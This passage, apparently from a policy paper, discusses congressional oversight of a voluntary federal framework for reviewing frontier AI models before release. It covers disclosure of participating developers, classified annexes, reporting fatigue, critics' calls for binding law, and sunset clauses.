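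Developers' statements also suggest they can accept more scrutiny. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in June, which Khan (2026) examined in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers as well as safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. The developers' support may depend on what they get in return, because the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from regulating the same subjects. The illustrative package offers no such benefit.

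A published list of members would also put pressure on companies. If four leading developers appeared on it and a fifth did not, customers and journalists would ask why. This pressure would discourage withdrawal but make the framework less voluntary. Officials could measure the effect by recording how many developers they invited and how many took part before and after publication. If participation fell sharply, Congress could narrow the audit without making the text secret again.

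### Would disclosure help attackers?

Some details are dangerous only in combination. Officials can safely publish a list of members and say that reviews last up to 30 days. But if they also announced when each review began, a spy would know when an unreleased model was on government computers. The agencies should therefore name developers when they join but keep each model's review dates secret until after its release.

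The classified annex covers the most sensitive material, but officials could also move anything awkward into it, including a clause on who decides or how a company may appeal. The FRONTIER Act's rule on redactions would help, because it requires a description of what is missing and a reason. Congress could apply the same rule to the framework. It could also let the chair or senior minority member of a committee ask for a second decision on whether a passage needed to be classified. The agency would still make that decision, so this would be a weaker check than review by a judge.

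An annex also adds risk by creating another copy of the secrets. This risk is small compared with that of storing the models themselves, and the intelligence committees already handle material at least as sensitive.

### Would anyone read the reports?

Congress ignores many of the reports it receives. According to Hollis, the State Department told GAO that it had about 500 other mandated reports. Hollis also observed that officials build careers by negotiating agreements but get little credit for reporting them. In 1988–89 and again in 2005–07, Congress cut off funding for agreements that the department reported late, yet GAO still found late reports two decades later.

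Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would send Congress only "anonymized and aggregated" information about safety incidents. So few developers are large enough to matter that an annual report detailed enough to be useful would reveal who they were, and hiding their identities might mean leaving out almost everything.

A short verdict, like the Huawei oversight board's "limited assurance", is more likely to succeed. Each year the auditors could rate how far officials had followed their own criteria for choosing partners, as "fully", "mostly" or "not reliably".

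Legislators are also more likely to read a report if they must soon vote on its subject, though the renewals of the 2015 act show that a vote does not guarantee attention. The right to request a document may therefore matter more than another routine report. One senator with a specific question obtained the El Salvador notes within about a month. A report that nobody opens in its first year may still be useful after a leak or an accident.

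### Would oversight make a bad scheme look legitimate?

Some critics think the framework should be law. On 16 September, 20 organisations told the Senate in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that voluntary transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits. That month, ten House members from both parties wrote that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The five senators who questioned the administration in August also thought a rigorous process required a statute, MeriTalk reported.

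These critics think a package of reports could do harm because it might let the administration describe the framework as properly supervised while a developer remained free to refuse a review. Legislators might also feel they had dealt with the problem.

Others object to the framework itself. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute regards it as a form of licensing, and publishing the terms of an improper licence would not make the licence proper. The Cato Institute (2026) made a similar point about the Case-Zablocki Act, writing that "transparency is not the same as consent". It noted that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee itself had written that reporting does not replace consultation with Congress.

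Expiry would partly address both groups' concerns, because Congress, which has never voted on the scheme, would have to do so to keep it. Supporters of binding rules could use the audit to show what voluntary reviews had missed. Opponents could end the reviews without winning a vote, since the reviews would lapse if Congress did nothing. However, a renewal would give the framework a legitimacy it now lacks, and it might pass as a few lines in a large spending bill, as all three extensions of the 2015 act did.

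The package could not make a reluctant developer submit a model, as critics who want a statute point out. But bills to make testing mandatory may take years to pass, and officials are reviewing models now. Even a compulsory system would involve private dealings over deadlines, redactions and early access, many of which the FRONTIER Act would leave unpublished. Congress would therefore need rules for officials whether or not it made testing compulsory.
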